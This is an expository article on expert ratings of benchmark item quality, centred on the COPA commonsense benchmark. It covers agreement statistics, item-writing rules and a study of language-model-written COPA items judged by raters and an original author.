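# Expert Ratings of Benchmark Item Quality and Their Relation to Model Accuracy

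## What a benchmark item is, and what quality adds to a correct answer

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers that researchers give to different models to compare them. An item is one such question, together with any answer options and the key, which is the answer its author marks as correct. An option that the author intends to be wrong is a distractor. A model's answering accuracy is the share of items it answers correctly.

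*Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, observes that hardly anyone cares about the particular questions in a benchmark. A reader who learns that a model answered 430 of 500 correctly takes the figure as a sign of some general ability, such as reasoning, and may deploy the model or rank its developer above another because of it. That inference depends on the items, and a more precise score does not help if they are poor. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Japan and the European Union, advises evaluators to inspect test items by hand where possible before they adopt a benchmark. The obvious fault to look for is a wrong answer key, but an item with a correct key can still be one that the benchmark's own authors would reject.

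### COPA and its distractors

The Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA) shows the difference well because its items are very short. Melissa Roemmele, Cosmin Bejan and Andrew Gordon published it in 2011 as a test of commonsense reasoning about cause and effect. Each item has a one-sentence premise describing an event, a question asking for either the cause or the result of that event, and two alternatives. In an example from *SemEval-2012 Task 7* (Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele, 2012), a man loses his balance on a ladder and the question asks what happened as a result. The key is "He fell off the ladder" and the distractor is "He climbed up the ladder". The benchmark has 1,000 items, half for development and half for testing. The position of the key is random, so guessing yields 50% (Gordon, *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*).

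The test-taker has to choose the *more* plausible alternative, so the key is correct only by comparison. A man who loses his balance may recover and go on climbing. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) showed participants premises from 105 COPA items with one alternative at a time (a drought and perished crops, or a drought and contaminated water) and asked for a likelihood between 0 and 100. Each pair received 25 to 30 ratings, and many were well away from either end of the scale. A COPA item therefore needs a distractor that is clearly less likely than the key but not absurd.

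According to Roemmele and Gordon (2024), in *From Test-Taking to Test-Making*, a study of COPA items that language models wrote, the distractor should also have some connection with the premise in meaning or in time, but no salient causal one. The reason is that programs used to answer such questions largely by counting how often words occur near each other in large bodies of text. In an item where a man falls unconscious and the question asks for the cause, the key is that an assailant struck him on the head, and the distractor is that the assailant took his wallet. Assailants, stolen wallets and unconscious men appear in the same stories, so such counts are a poor guide to the answer, and it helps to know that losing a wallet does not make someone unconscious.

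This worked for some years. In 2012 the best systems scored between 60% and 65%, against about 99% for people. COPA is now nearly solved. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports about 99% for Claude 3 Opus, already an old model in late 2026. Evaluators call such a benchmark saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the strongest models. Saturation is a serious defect in a test of answering, but it matters less to a study of item writing, which tests whether a model can produce an item that COPA's authors would have wanted.

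### What the original check established

Before releasing COPA, its developers had two raters answer all 1,000 items. The raters disagreed on 26, which the developers replaced with new items that had perfect agreement. Gordon and colleagues report the overall agreement as a Cohen's kappa of 0.965.

Kappa is a measure of chance-corrected agreement. Suppose that two raters answer ten two-option items and choose the same option on nine. This is 90% agreement, but two people tossing coins would agree on about five of the ten. Kappa asks how much of the remaining distance the raters covered:

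κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8

A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. (The same sum applied to 26 disagreements in 1,000 gives about 0.95, a little below the published figure. Gordon and colleagues do not account for the difference, which is too small to affect the conclusion.)

Later testing has supported the COPA answer keys. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) reports that three online workers answered each of 100 COPA items, and the majority chose the key on every item. Agreement among the workers was 0.973, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters.

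Yet the same researchers found a fault that checking the keys would not have revealed. They trained RoBERTa, a language model of the time, on the alternatives alone. Without the premise to reason from, it should have scored 50%, but it averaged 59.6% because small words hinted at the answer. In about a fifth of the development items, the word "a" appeared in only one of the two alternatives, and that alternative was the key in 57.5% of those cases. No single item is faulty, and the imbalance exists only across the collection, so a rater or author reading items one at a time could not be expected to notice it.

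To remedy this, they paired each development item with a new one that had the same alternatives but a different premise, so that the old distractor became the correct answer. For example, if the alternatives are bleach and a patch, bleach is the likelier cause when a stain has come out of a shirt, and the patch is likelier when the shirt no longer has a hole. Online workers answered a sample of 100 items from the balanced set. The majority was right on 97%, only slightly worse than before, but agreement between workers, measured by kappa, fell to 0.798. The researchers conceded that some of the new items were tricky at first glance. Items that most people answer correctly can therefore still differ considerably in how readily people agree on the answer.

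### Four tests of an item

When a language model writes the items, checking has to start with a more basic question than it did in 2011, because the output may not be an item at all. Roemmele and Gordon put their model-written items through four tests, each covering a requirement that the previous one did not.

A program runs the format test. It checks that the output has a premise, a key and a distractor in the expected places, that no two of these parts are identical, and that the text doesn't just copy an existing COPA item. It doesn't check whether the item makes sense, so nonsense in the right layout passes.

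In the consistency test, the model that wrote an item later answers it. The two alternatives have neutral labels, and the model must choose the one it wrote as the key. A failure is hard to interpret because the item may be bad or the model may be bad at answering, and a pass shows only that the model's answer matches its own key. Roemmele and Gordon used the result to describe the models and did not discard the items that failed.

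In the validity test, an expert rater first removes items whose key is not the more plausible alternative. Two outside raters then answer the rest without knowing the key, and an item is valid if both choose it. One model-written item that failed is about what happened after someone ate moldy bread, with vomiting as the key and an unusual stomachache as the distractor. Both are equally likely, so the item has no correct answer. "Valid" has a much narrower meaning here than in measurement theory, where, as Stanford AIMS Lab explains, validity concerns whether evidence supports the intended interpretation of a test's scores. A benchmark made up entirely of valid items may therefore still measure the wrong thing.

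The last step is the acceptance test, in which one of the people who wrote the original COPA items reads each valid item and decides whether they would add it to the benchmark. If they would, it is an accepted item. The test relies on a person's judgment because many of the criteria are unwritten.

An item can pass the validity test but fail the acceptance test, as one written by the model Falcon-40B did. Its premise was that a woman was arrested, and it asked for the cause. The key was "She stole something" and the distractor was "She was a zombie". The outside raters chose the theft, so the item is valid. The expert author rejected it because the distractor is implausible in any context, so a test-taker can eliminate it without thinking about why people get arrested. The original item about the stolen wallet doesn't allow this shortcut, because taking a wallet is an ordinary thing for an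 assailant to do and is wrong only as a cause of unconsciousness. Only the wallet item requires much causal reasoning, although both items have a correct key.

Researchers use "high-quality" for both standards, which makes the distinction easy to lose. Roemmele and Gordon use the phrase only for accepted items. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which introduced a set of causal questions built from news articles, applied it to any question that at least two of three volunteers answered correctly, and 232 of 260 questions (89.2%) qualified. This standard is close to the validity test but far from the acceptance test, and the zombie item would easily have met it.

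Results of these tests usually appear as proportions, whose meaning depends on the denominator. Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, of which 40 are valid, and the author accepts 24 of the valid ones. The acceptance rate is the share of valid items that are accepted, 24/40, or 0.60. The yield is the share of all outputs that are accepted, 24/100, or 0.24. Another model with only 10 valid items in 100 outputs, 6 of them accepted, has the same acceptance rate but a quarter of the yield. The two models therefore write equally well when judged on their valid items, but not when judged on their whole output.

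### Two meanings of "quality tracks accuracy"

The natural expectation that item quality and answering accuracy go together can mean two different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

It may be a claim about models: those that answer a benchmark well also write better items for it. Each model then contributes a pair of numbers, its answering accuracy and its acceptance rate, and the usual way to relate them is a rank correlation. Take four models that rank A, B, C, D as answerers and A, C, B, D as writers. Models B and C are each one place out and the others match. Spearman's coefficient squares these differences in rank (*d*), adds them up and scales the total by the number of models (*n*):

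ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.8

A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings are identical and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. It depends only on order, so it can be high whether the gaps between models are large or tiny, and even if all the models write badly. It can also be used to compare things other than models. When Kamath and colleagues had new participants rate 30 of their items again, the average ratings in the two rounds had a rank correlation of 0.98, which is good evidence that the first round's results were not due to chance.

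The other claim is that test-takers answer better items more accurately, or less accurately, than worse ones. Here each item contributes one pair of values, the author's verdict on it and the share of test-takers who answer it correctly. The direction is hard to predict. An absurd distractor, such as a zombie, makes a bad item easy, so removing such items should lower accuracy on the rest. Vague wording makes a bad item hard without testing reasoning, so removing those items should raise it. The news-based questions in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* illustrate this roughly. Claude's accuracy rose from 69.2% on the full set to 73.3% on the 232 questions that passed the volunteers' check, while Llama 2's fell from 56.5% to 54.7%. With so few questions, chance alone could produce shifts of this size, and the filter was based on whether people answered correctly, not on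 an expert author's judgment of quality.

The two relations can even run in opposite directions within the same data, as these invented figures show:

| Model | Acceptance rate of the items it writes | Its accuracy on accepted items | Its accuracy on rejected items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 90% | 98% |
| Weak | 40% | 60% | 75% |

The strong model answers both kinds of item more accurately than the other model, and the expert author accepts more of what it writes, so quality rises with accuracy when we compare models. But both models are less accurate on the items that the author accepts, so quality falls as accuracy rises when we compare items.

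## Evidence from documents: which authoring standards are written down

An expert who rejects an item with a correct key must be applying a standard beyond correctness, and the obvious place to look for it is the guidance that benchmark authors have published. The published guidance for COPA is little more than one rule about distractors. Educators, who have been writing questions for much longer, have lists of dozens of rules. Some recent benchmarks that take questions from outside experts also publish their requirements.

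### COPA's rule for distractors

According to Roemmele and Gordon, a COPA item writer starts with two events that have a clear cause-and-effect relation, using one as the premise and the other as the key. The third event, the distractor, is especially hard to write because it must be related to the premise without a salient causal link, a rule set out in the 2011 paper that introduced COPA.

The word-association programs that the rule was meant to defeat relied on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would produce:

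PMI(*x*, *y*) = log [ p(*x*, *y*) / (p(*x*) × p(*y*)) ]

Here p(*x*) is the probability that a short stretch of text contains the word *x*, and p(*x*, *y*) is the probability that it contains both words. Suppose that "ladder" occurs in one stretch in 1,000 and "fell" in one in 100. If the two words occurred independently, they would appear together in one stretch in 100,000. If they actually appear together in one in 10,000, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is positive. The program calculates this for the words of the premise and of each alternative, and picks the alternative with the stronger association. It would probably do well when the distractor is unrelated to the premise, for example if the premise is that a man loses his balance and the distractor is that he files a tax return.

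The early results suggest that the rule worked. Gordon and colleagues compared several such programs on the 500 test items. One that took its counts from nearly a million personal stories on weblogs scored 65.2%. With 10.4 million stories, the same method scored 65.4%, a gain of one item. So small a gain is expected if the distractors share the premise's vocabulary, because more text then only confirms that both alternatives fit. But 65% is well above the 50% expected from guessing, so word association must have given away some answers. Gordon and colleagues also had no version of COPA written without the rule, so they could not measure how much of the difficulty came from it.

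Someone new to the rule would have to make judgment calls to apply it. On COPA's official page, Gordon gives an item in which someone knocks on a neighbor's door. The correct answer is that the neighbor invited the person in, and the distractor is that the neighbor left his house. A knock can bring a neighbor outside, so whether this causal link is "salient" depends on how one imagines the scene. Another item has the opposite problem. A girl received a trophy because she won a spelling bee, and the distractor, that she made a new friend, has no causal link with the trophy but little other connection to it either. The rule was evidently applied with some latitude, and its wording doesn't show how much.

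### What educators write down

Student exams have a much fuller tradition of written authoring standards. Thomas Haladyna and Steven Downing published a taxonomy of item-writing rules in 1989. In 2002, they and Michael Rodriguez revised it into 31 guidelines covering content, format, style, the answer options and the stem (the part of an item that poses the question).

Tarrant, Knierim and colleagues (2006), in *The frequency of item writing flaws in multiple-choice questions*, turned this literature into a checklist for auditing real examinations. They gathered 32 guidelines from the most cited works, including Haladyna's, applied them to 250 questions from a nursing department in Hong Kong, and kept the 19 that these questions violated. A violation of one of these guidelines is an item-writing flaw. *Multiple-Choice-Item Formats* (2003), from a manual by the US National Board of Medical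 Examiners (NBME), distinguishes flaws that help test-wise examinees find the answer without knowing the subject from flaws that add irrelevant difficulty.

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used language models to check 12 multiple-choice benchmarks against 19 item-writing rules, and they give an example of each breach. The key must not repeat words from the stem, but one item asks what you do in the evening if you return to work in the morning, and its key is "leave work". Distractors must be plausible, but a question about a probability offers 1.5 as an option, although a probability cannot exceed 1. There must be one best answer, but an item about where to get something woolen that can't be worn offers both a fabric store and a clothing factory. Numerical options must be in order, but one item lists 18, 22, 20, 30 and 28 cm. The rubric also advises against negative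 stems, such as those that end in "EXCEPT", because, according to Tarrant and colleagues, they are a poor measure of what students know.

Balepur and colleagues also treat an item with two or more breaches as unacceptable. They credit this convention to Tarrant and colleagues, but the 2006 paper sets no such threshold. It only counts flaws. Of 2,770 examination questions, 46.2% had at least one flaw and 12.3% had two or more. The convention avoids rejecting an item for one minor breach, but it ignores how serious each breach is. An item whose only breach is having two correct answers passes, while one with a negative stem and unsorted numbers fails.

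An item can also satisfy all 19 rules without testing the kind of thinking its users want to test. Tarrant and colleagues separately classified each nursing question as requiring either recall and basic comprehension or application and analysis. Of the 1,490 questions without a flaw, 1,288 (86%) required only recall or basic comprehension. The researchers thought this was far too many because nurses have to apply what they know, but the checklist has no rule about the level of thinking a question should require.

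### Rules for outside contributors

Organizers who collect items from strangers have to tell them what kind of item they want. David Rein and colleagues did so for GPQA (2023), a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who had doctorates or were working toward them. Each question had to be one that other experts in the field could answer but skilled people from other fields would get wrong, even with web access. To apply this standard, one expert answered each question, its writer had a chance to revise it, a second expert answered it, and then three people from outside the field tried it.

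For Humanity's Last Exam (2025), the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI asked for original questions with unambiguous answers that a web search would not find. A program tested each submission on several leading models, and only questions that the models failed to answer correctly went on to expert reviewers. For FrontierMath (2024), Epoch AI asked for original mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check and that a solver has almost no chance of guessing.

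Someone without subject knowledge could apply many of these rules, because they concern what can be observed when someone attempts an item. But such a rule can pass an item for the wrong reason. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong, and the filter will treat the item as difficult. Only a reviewer who knows the subject can tell a difficult item from one with a wrong answer key.

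### Which rules a stranger could apply

The written rules differ in how much a person has to know before applying them:

| Rule | Where it comes from | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical options are in order | 19-rule rubric | The text alone |
| The stem avoids "not" and "except" | 19-rule rubric | The text alone |
| Leading models fail the question | Humanity's Last Exam | Access to the models and a key |
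| There is exactly one best answer | 19-rule rubric | Knowledge of the subject |
| The answer is nearly impossible to guess | FrontierMath | Mathematical expertise |
| The distractors are plausible | 19-rule rubric | Knowledge of the subject and of likely mistakes |
| The distractor has no salient causal link with the premise | COPA | Common sense, and the authors' idea of "salient" |
| The item addresses important content | Medical examiners' manual | A view of what the test is for |

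The last two need an insider, or at least someone who has learned what the insiders want.

Attempts to automate the 19-rule rubric give a rough idea of how much harder it is to check rules about meaning than rules about visible form. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026) reviews results for SAQUET, a program that looks for the 19 flaws, on 271 questions that experts had already labeled. It reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only if a program finds most of the flaws and raises few false alarms. SAQUET scored 1.00 for a blank in the middle of a stem and at least 0.91 for "none of the above". Depending on the subject, it scored from 0 to 0.58 for ambiguous wording and from 0 to 0.46 for more than one correct answer. Some of these scores rest on very few cases (only 12 of the questions had more than one correct answer),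 so the exact values mean little, but the difference between the two kinds of rules is large.

A program is an imperfect substitute for a human stranger, who would understand the questions better. Untrained people can't easily replace experts either. Balepur and colleagues decided against using online workers to label flaws because earlier research had found that such workers disagreed with experts 25% of the time.

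### How many benchmarks report any check

Balepur and colleagues also looked at how often benchmark authors report any quality control. They searched for papers that introduced multiple-choice benchmarks, found 39 from 2013 to 2025, and read each to see whether the authors described any check on quality and whether they compared the result with other datasets. They found no quality control in nine of the 39 papers (23%) and no comparison in 49%.

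These figures measure what authors report, and some may have checked their items without mentioning it. Several of the papers that don't mention checks took their questions from human examinations, and their authors assumed that the questions were good. That assumption was optimistic, since nearly half of the Hong Kong nursing questions had a flaw.

The remaining 77% report quality control, but any described check counts. COPA's two-rater check would qualify, although it doesn't show which valid items an author would refuse. The share of benchmarks with published authoring standards must therefore be lower than 77%, perhaps much lower, and the survey doesn't measure it.

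### Why standards stay unwritten

Part of the explanation is that nobody outside research needs standards for benchmark items. A nursing school answers to licensing bodies and the public, and Tarrant and colleagues argue that it has an ethical and legal responsibility to examine students properly. A student who fails because of a bad question may lose a career and can complain, whereas a language model can't. Benchmarks have no use beyond research, which Roemmele and Gordon give as a reason why even the people who write benchmark items do not always understand the standards clearly. They add that the standards have little connection with other kinds of writing, so a new author can't rely on knowing what makes a good news report or short story.

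Another reason is that people often discover a standard only when something violates it. D. Royce Sadler, an Australian researcher on educational assessment, described this in *Formative Assessment and the Design of Instructional Systems* (1989). He distinguished manifest criteria, which a judge consciously attends to, from latent criteria, which stay in the background until some feature of the work draws attention to them. A teacher who marks an essay for its argument may not think about handwriting until a page is illegible. The teacher would have agreed beforehand that an essay must be legible, but had no occasion to mention it.

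COPA's written rules have similar gaps. They require a distractor to have a connection with the premise, because the items had to be designed against word association. There was less reason to write that a distractor must be possible in the ordinary world, since a human trying to write a sensible item is unlikely to come up with anything like Falcon-40B's zombie. If Sadler is right, no one can list all such criteria, because no one can foresee every way an item might go wrong. Model-written items are likely to reveal criteria that years of human writing left latent, because models make different mistakes.

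Authors also pass on standards through examples, so they have less need to put them into words. They use examples even when they have written rules. CSAI (2019), a guide for people who write English-language-arts tests for American schools, lists its rules and then gives thirteen annotated items, many with a flawed version. Balepur and colleagues asked language models to detect the 19 flaws and gave them each rule's name and definition, together with three flawed and three flawless questions. Roemmele and Gordon gave their models no rules, only three existing COPA items and an opening for a fourth in each prompt.

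Examples can convey much that is hard to state, such as the usual length of a premise or how ordinary the events should be. But the COPA prompts included only accepted items. A writer who sees only accepted items learns what is typical but has to guess the limits of what is acceptable. The guide for school tests avoids this problem by including flawed versions of items.

Finally, some standards are easy to state but hard to state in a way that two people would apply alike. Triviality is the clearest case. Haladyna and Downing told item writers to avoid trivial material, and NBME puts important content first among its criteria for a good question and calls it essential. The 19-rule rubric has no rule of this kind. Balepur and colleagues count that as an advantage, since they chose the rubric partly because it leaves out subjective rules such as this one. (Tarrant and colleagues don't mention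 subjectivity as a reason. They kept the rules that their 250 trial questions had broken.)

The COPA author rejects some valid items because they are trivial. In one such item, written by Llama 2 70B, students cleaned a beach. The key is that the beach was clean, and the distractor is that it was polluted. The right answer is obvious, but the key does little more than repeat the premise. The rubric might exclude this item by accident, because it forbids repeating words from the stem and "clean" echoes "cleaned". If the key were "There was no litter left on the sand", the item would no longer break that rule but would be just as trivial.

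The word "trivial" also has a different meaning in the two settings. In an examination, a trivial question asks about a fact that isn't worth learning. The educators' rule against such questions would exclude most of COPA, since no one needs to study what happens when a bottle tips over. In COPA, the objection was to inferences so short that they hardly test reasoning.

### Whether everything should be written down

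Benchmark authors have good reason to write down more of their standards than COPA did. When one expert selects items without a written rule, outsiders can't tell whether a rejection reflects a shared standard or personal taste. Contributors can't correct their items before submitting them, and the standard may be lost when the expert leaves. With a written rule, different people can reach the same decision, and critics can identify items that shouldn't have passed.

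Written rules can also catch faults that expert reading misses, such as the small words in COPA that were clues to the key. The remedy in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* amounts to requiring that each alternative occur once as the key and once as the distractor. A program can check this quickly across the whole collection, without subjective judgment.

The argument against judging items by authoring rules is that an item can break a rule for good reason, or follow one without being any better for it. Moore and Diana point out that words such as "always" are often a giveaway in an answer option but may be correct in a mathematical statement, and that an underscore in a programming question isn't a blank to fill in. Balepur and colleagues concede that "none of the above" is useful for testing whether a model will decline to choose. They nevertheless applied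 all 19 rules to every benchmark. Every item they sampled from HellaSwag, a set of commonsense questions with machine-written endings, broke at least two rules, and the average item broke 44% of them. Some of these violations surely reflect bad writing, but HellaSwag asks which ending best continues an unfinished passage, so the rule that the stem must state the whole problem penalizes the format itself.

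Following the rules can even damage an item by changing what it tests. Moore and Diana describe a trial in which a system built on GPT-4o revised 20 macroeconomics questions to meet six written guidelines. Experts judged 17 of the revised questions flawless, but only 14 still tested the intended content. At least three questions therefore met the guidelines but no longer tested what their author intended. The trial was small, but it shows the risk of treating the written rules as the whole standard.

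These objections are strong against using a checklist alone to decide which items to keep. They are much weaker if an expert can reject an item that breaks no rule, or keep one that does, as long as the expert records the reason. Moore and Diana recommend something close to this for automated checks. Reviewers would first note the item's format and intended test-takers, and could then mark a rule as not applicable or the case as uncertain. If Sadler is right, the record would never be complete, but it would grow with each surprising item. It would also give newcomers a collection of rejected items alongside the accepted ones, which COPA lacks. Roemmele and Gordon have since supplied a first version of such a collection by releasing all their model-written items with the raters' verdicts.

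## An expert author's verdict on model-written COPA items

The released verdicts come from an experiment that Roemmele and Gordon published in November 2024. They wanted to know whether language models could write COPA items, and whether the models that answered COPA well also wrote better items. In *My Chapter in AI Storytelling at ICT*, Roemmele (2024) recalls that COPA was her internship project in 2010, when Gordon was her adviser.

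### The models and their two tasks

The study used eleven open models from six families, most of them released in 2022 or 2023. The smallest was Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the largest was BLOOM-176B, with 176 billion, from a large research collaboration. Between them in size were models from the Falcon, Llama 2, Mistral and MPT families. All are far weaker than the models of late 2026.

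Each model first answered the 500 COPA test items. The prompt contained four solved examples from the development half, the new item, and the beginning of a sentence for the model to complete with "1" or "2". Accuracy ranged from 53.2%, barely above chance, to 97.6%. Larger models did better within each family, but size did not predict accuracy well across families. BLOOM-176B had the third-lowest accuracy, while the much smaller Phi-2 had the third-highest. Microsoft had trained Phi-2 on text chosen or generated to be rich in commonsense knowledge, which may have helped.

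For the writing task, each prompt contained three items from the development half, either all about causes or all about results. The labels "More Plausible Alternative" and "Less Plausible Alternative" marked the key and the distractor. The prompt ended with "Premise:", and the model continued from there. Each model received 500 prompts for causes and 500 for results, every one with a different set of items.

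The models also generated text differently in the two tasks. They always gave their most probable output when answering items, but when writing items they picked each word at random from the most likely candidates so that the items would vary. Unlike a human author, they could not revise or discard an item, so the study measures the quality of first drafts.

### Format and consistency

Between 976 and 993 of each model's 1,000 outputs passed the format test. BLOOM-7B, the weakest model at answering, produced 983 that passed, so imitating the layout of a COPA item evidently requires very little of the ability that COPA tests.

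Every output that failed for copying a COPA item had copied one of the three examples in its prompt. Roemmele and Gordon also checked for looser borrowing by comparing three-word sequences. Only 8% to 12% of the sequences in the generated items also appeared in COPA, and some of those would be ordinary phrases. This check would miss a close paraphrase, but the low overlap makes wholesale recycling unlikely.

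In the consistency test, the share of answers that matched the model's own key ranged from 51% for Falcon-7B to 86% for Llama 2 70B. These shares had a rank correlation of 0.97 with accuracy on the original COPA. This high correlation is not very surprising, because the consistency test also tests how models answer questions.

The researchers later repeated the test using only items that people had judged valid, which helps separate bad items from bad answering. Llama 2 70B chose the answer it had marked as correct 98.6% of the time, so most of its earlier failures must have involved faulty items. Falcon-7B scored 50% on its 34 valid items, the score expected from guessing, so it had written some valid items that it couldn't answer.

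### From 3,300 outputs to 914 valid items

Human review is slow, so Roemmele and Gordon drew a random sample of 300 correctly formatted outputs from each model, 3,300 in all. The expert rater, who could see the answer key, passed 1,033 of them (31%).

Those items then went to outside raters recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Each rater answered 50 items for $6. Two raters answered each item, and both chose the keyed answer on 914 items, which is 88% of the items they saw and 28% of the original sample.

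After an expert had discarded two-thirds of the model-written items, outside raters agreed on the rest with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79. Gordon and colleagues had reported a kappa of 0.965 for the human-written items, without an expert first removing the bad ones. The remaining model-written items were therefore less clear-cut than the human-written ones.

Many of the invalid items look like COPA items because they are short and concern everyday events, but the key is not clearly better than the distractor. One item by BLOOM-7B gives eating ice cream as the cause of a woman's polio. In one by Llama 2 7B, people open an envelope. The key is that they find $1,000 and the distractor is that they find nothing, but the premise gives no reason to expect either. In one by Falcon-40B, the two possible results of a stubbed toe are flinching and wincing, which are practically the same.

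The validity rates depend heavily on the first expert, who eliminated 2,267 items, while the outside raters eliminated only another 119. These raters never saw the items the expert had rejected, so they could correct the expert for being too lenient but not for being too strict.

### The author's verdicts

The valid items then went to the COPA author for the acceptance test. The results for all eleven models, in order of answering accuracy, are as follows:

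| Model | Answering accuracy | Consistency | Validity rate | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 97.6% | 85.8% | 46.3% | 61.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 93.8% | 77.7% | 31.0% | 66.3% |
| Phi-2 | 90.2% | 82.8% | 44.0% | 62.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 85.0% | 75.3% | 33.0% | 54.1% |
| MPT-30B | 84.8% | 70.1% | 30.0% | 56.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 84.4% | 73.3% | 34.3% | 56.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 82.6% | 67.3% | 19.7% | 44.8% |
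| MPT-7B | 65.6% | 60.2% | 22.3% | 47.0% |
| BLOOM-176B | 57.6% | 58.8% | 22.7% | 50.0% |
| Falcon-7B | 53.8% | 50.5% | 11.3% | 50.0% |
| BLOOM-7B | 53.2% | 51.2% | 10.0% | 53.3% |

The acceptance rates correspond to 515 accepted items out of 908, or 57%. (The total is 908 rather than 914 because the researchers had dropped one item from each odd-sized set for another analysis, and the published rates fit only the reduced sets.) The author rejected the other 393 items, or 43%, although the first expert and both outside raters had all agreed with the key, so for COPA at least, having a correct answer was often not enough to make an item acceptable.

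The models that answered COPA well tended to do better at both stages. Answering accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the validity rate and 0.76 with the acceptance rate. If accuracy and acceptance rankings were unrelated, a correlation as strong as the second would appear less than 1% of the time (*p* = .007). The 0.76 is still imprecise, because there were only eleven models and some were closely related.

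Two models account for most of the mismatch between the orderings. Llama 2 7B ranked seventh in accuracy but had the lowest acceptance rate. BLOOM-7B ranked last in accuracy but seventh in acceptance, because the author accepted 16 of its 30 valid items. A difference of two or three items would have moved it several places, and many of the other gaps between acceptance rates are also small enough to be due to chance.

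The models differed much more in how often they wrote a valid item than in how often the author accepted a valid one. The highest validity rate is nearly five times the lowest, while the highest acceptance rate is about one and a half times the lowest. Llama 2 70B produced 85 accepted items from 300 sampled outputs, a yield of 28%, and BLOOM-7B produced 16 from 300, a yield of 5%. Most of that gap comes from validity, since the two models' acceptance rates are only eight points apart.

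### Why the author refused valid items

Roemmele and Gordon list the five most common problems among the refused items, with an example of each:

| Problem | Premise and question | Key | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The distractor is implausible in any context | A woman was arrested. Why? | She stole something | She was a zombie |
| The link between premise and key is trivial | Students cleaned a beach. What resulted? | The beach was clean | The beach was polluted |
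| The key is related to the premise but hardly causes it | A sales associate spoke to a customer. Why? | The customer made a purchase | The associate went on vacation |
| The distractor is also a plausible effect, though less immediate | Someone broke their nose. What resulted? | The nose started bleeding | They took a week off work |
| The link depends on unstated assumptions | A landlord is sending eviction notices. What resulted? | The tenant had to leave | The landlord offered a lower rent |

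In the sales item, a purchase and a conversation go together, but the conversation more naturally comes first. The outside raters probably chose the purchase because an associate on vacation would not be talking to customers. They could reach the key by eliminating the distractor, without finding the key a good explanation.

The nose item has the opposite problem, because bleeding and a week off work are both plausible results of a broken nose. The raters could agree on the correct answer because bleeding starts at once, so the item tests which effect comes sooner rather than which event is an effect.

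The eviction item leaves too much for the reader to supply. The premise doesn't mention a particular tenant, and a notice does not by itself remove anyone, so the reader has to assume that this tenant received a notice and that it took effect. People make such assumptions easily, which would explain why the raters agreed.

These three refusals follow fairly directly from COPA's written guidance on causal links, which the earlier tests did not check.

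The zombie and beach items broke unwritten standards, though descriptions of COPA contain hints of both. Kamath and colleagues describe the alternatives as designed to be at least slightly plausible, which excludes zombies. In 2012 Gordon and colleagues contrasted COPA with tests of entailment, the relation in which the truth of one sentence guarantees the truth of another. COPA was meant for inferences that are reasonable but could be wrong. If students have cleaned a beach, it is almost guaranteed to be clean, so the beach item comes close to testing entailment.

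Roemmele and Gordon don't count how many of the 393 refusals fall under each problem or say whether the author noted a reason with each verdict, so it is unknown how many refusals were due to unwritten standards. The line between those standards and the validity test is also unclear. They describe the invalid envelope item in much the same terms as the valid sales item, as having a key with some connection to the premise but no clear causal one. The two items differ in that the sales item has a worse distractor.

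### What the author accepted

Falcon-40B, which wrote the zombie item, also wrote one that the author accepted. Its premise is that a reader was puzzled by a joke, and the task is to choose what happened as a result. The correct answer is that she looked up the explanation, and the distractor is that she laughed.

People normally laugh at jokes, so a test-taker can't immediately dismiss the distractor. The words "joke" and "laughed" also often occur together. A program that relied on word association would probably choose the distractor, as would a person who skimmed the premise and missed the word "puzzled". Someone who is puzzled has not understood the joke, so she is less likely to laugh and has a reason to look for an explanation. If the reader in the premise had understood the joke, the distractor would be the better answer, which means the item depends on the causal relation it is supposed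 to test.

According to Roemmele and Gordon, the distractor in each accepted item is closely related to the premise, but its causal link to the premise is less clear than the key's.

The phrase "compared with" leaves room for judgment, as another accepted item shows. MPT-30B wrote that a student x-rayed a patient's arm. The key is that he discovered the arm was broken, and the distractor is that he put it in a cast. A cast is also a plausible consequence of an x-ray, though a later one, so the item has much the same structure as the broken-nose item that the author rejected. The different verdicts may be principled, because a cast depends on what the x-ray reveals, so the discovery has to come first, whereas time off work can follow from a broken nose whether or not it bleeds. Or the author may have been more lenient with the x-ray item. The published examples don't show which explanation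 is right, and a second verdict on the same items would have helped.

### Easier than the originals

Ten of the eleven models answered the valid generated items more accurately than the original test items. The gain ranged from 1 percentage point for Llama 2 70B, which had little room to improve, to almost 11 for MPT-7B. The exception was BLOOM-7B, which scored close to chance on both.

Roemmele and Gordon suggest the cause may resemble model collapse, in which models trained on machine-generated text gradually lose the rarer patterns of human writing. A model asked for everyday causes and effects may tend to produce the most common ones, which are also the easiest for other models to recognize.

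Another possible explanation is the selection process. COPA's developers had replaced under 3% of their items, while the expert and outside raters in the 2024 study removed 72% of the sample and may have discarded some sound but difficult items along with the bad ones. The valid set still contained the items that the author later refused, including easy ones like the zombie and the beach. Roemmele and Gordon don't report accuracy separately for accepted and refused items, so it is unclear whether the accepted ones were as easy as the rest.

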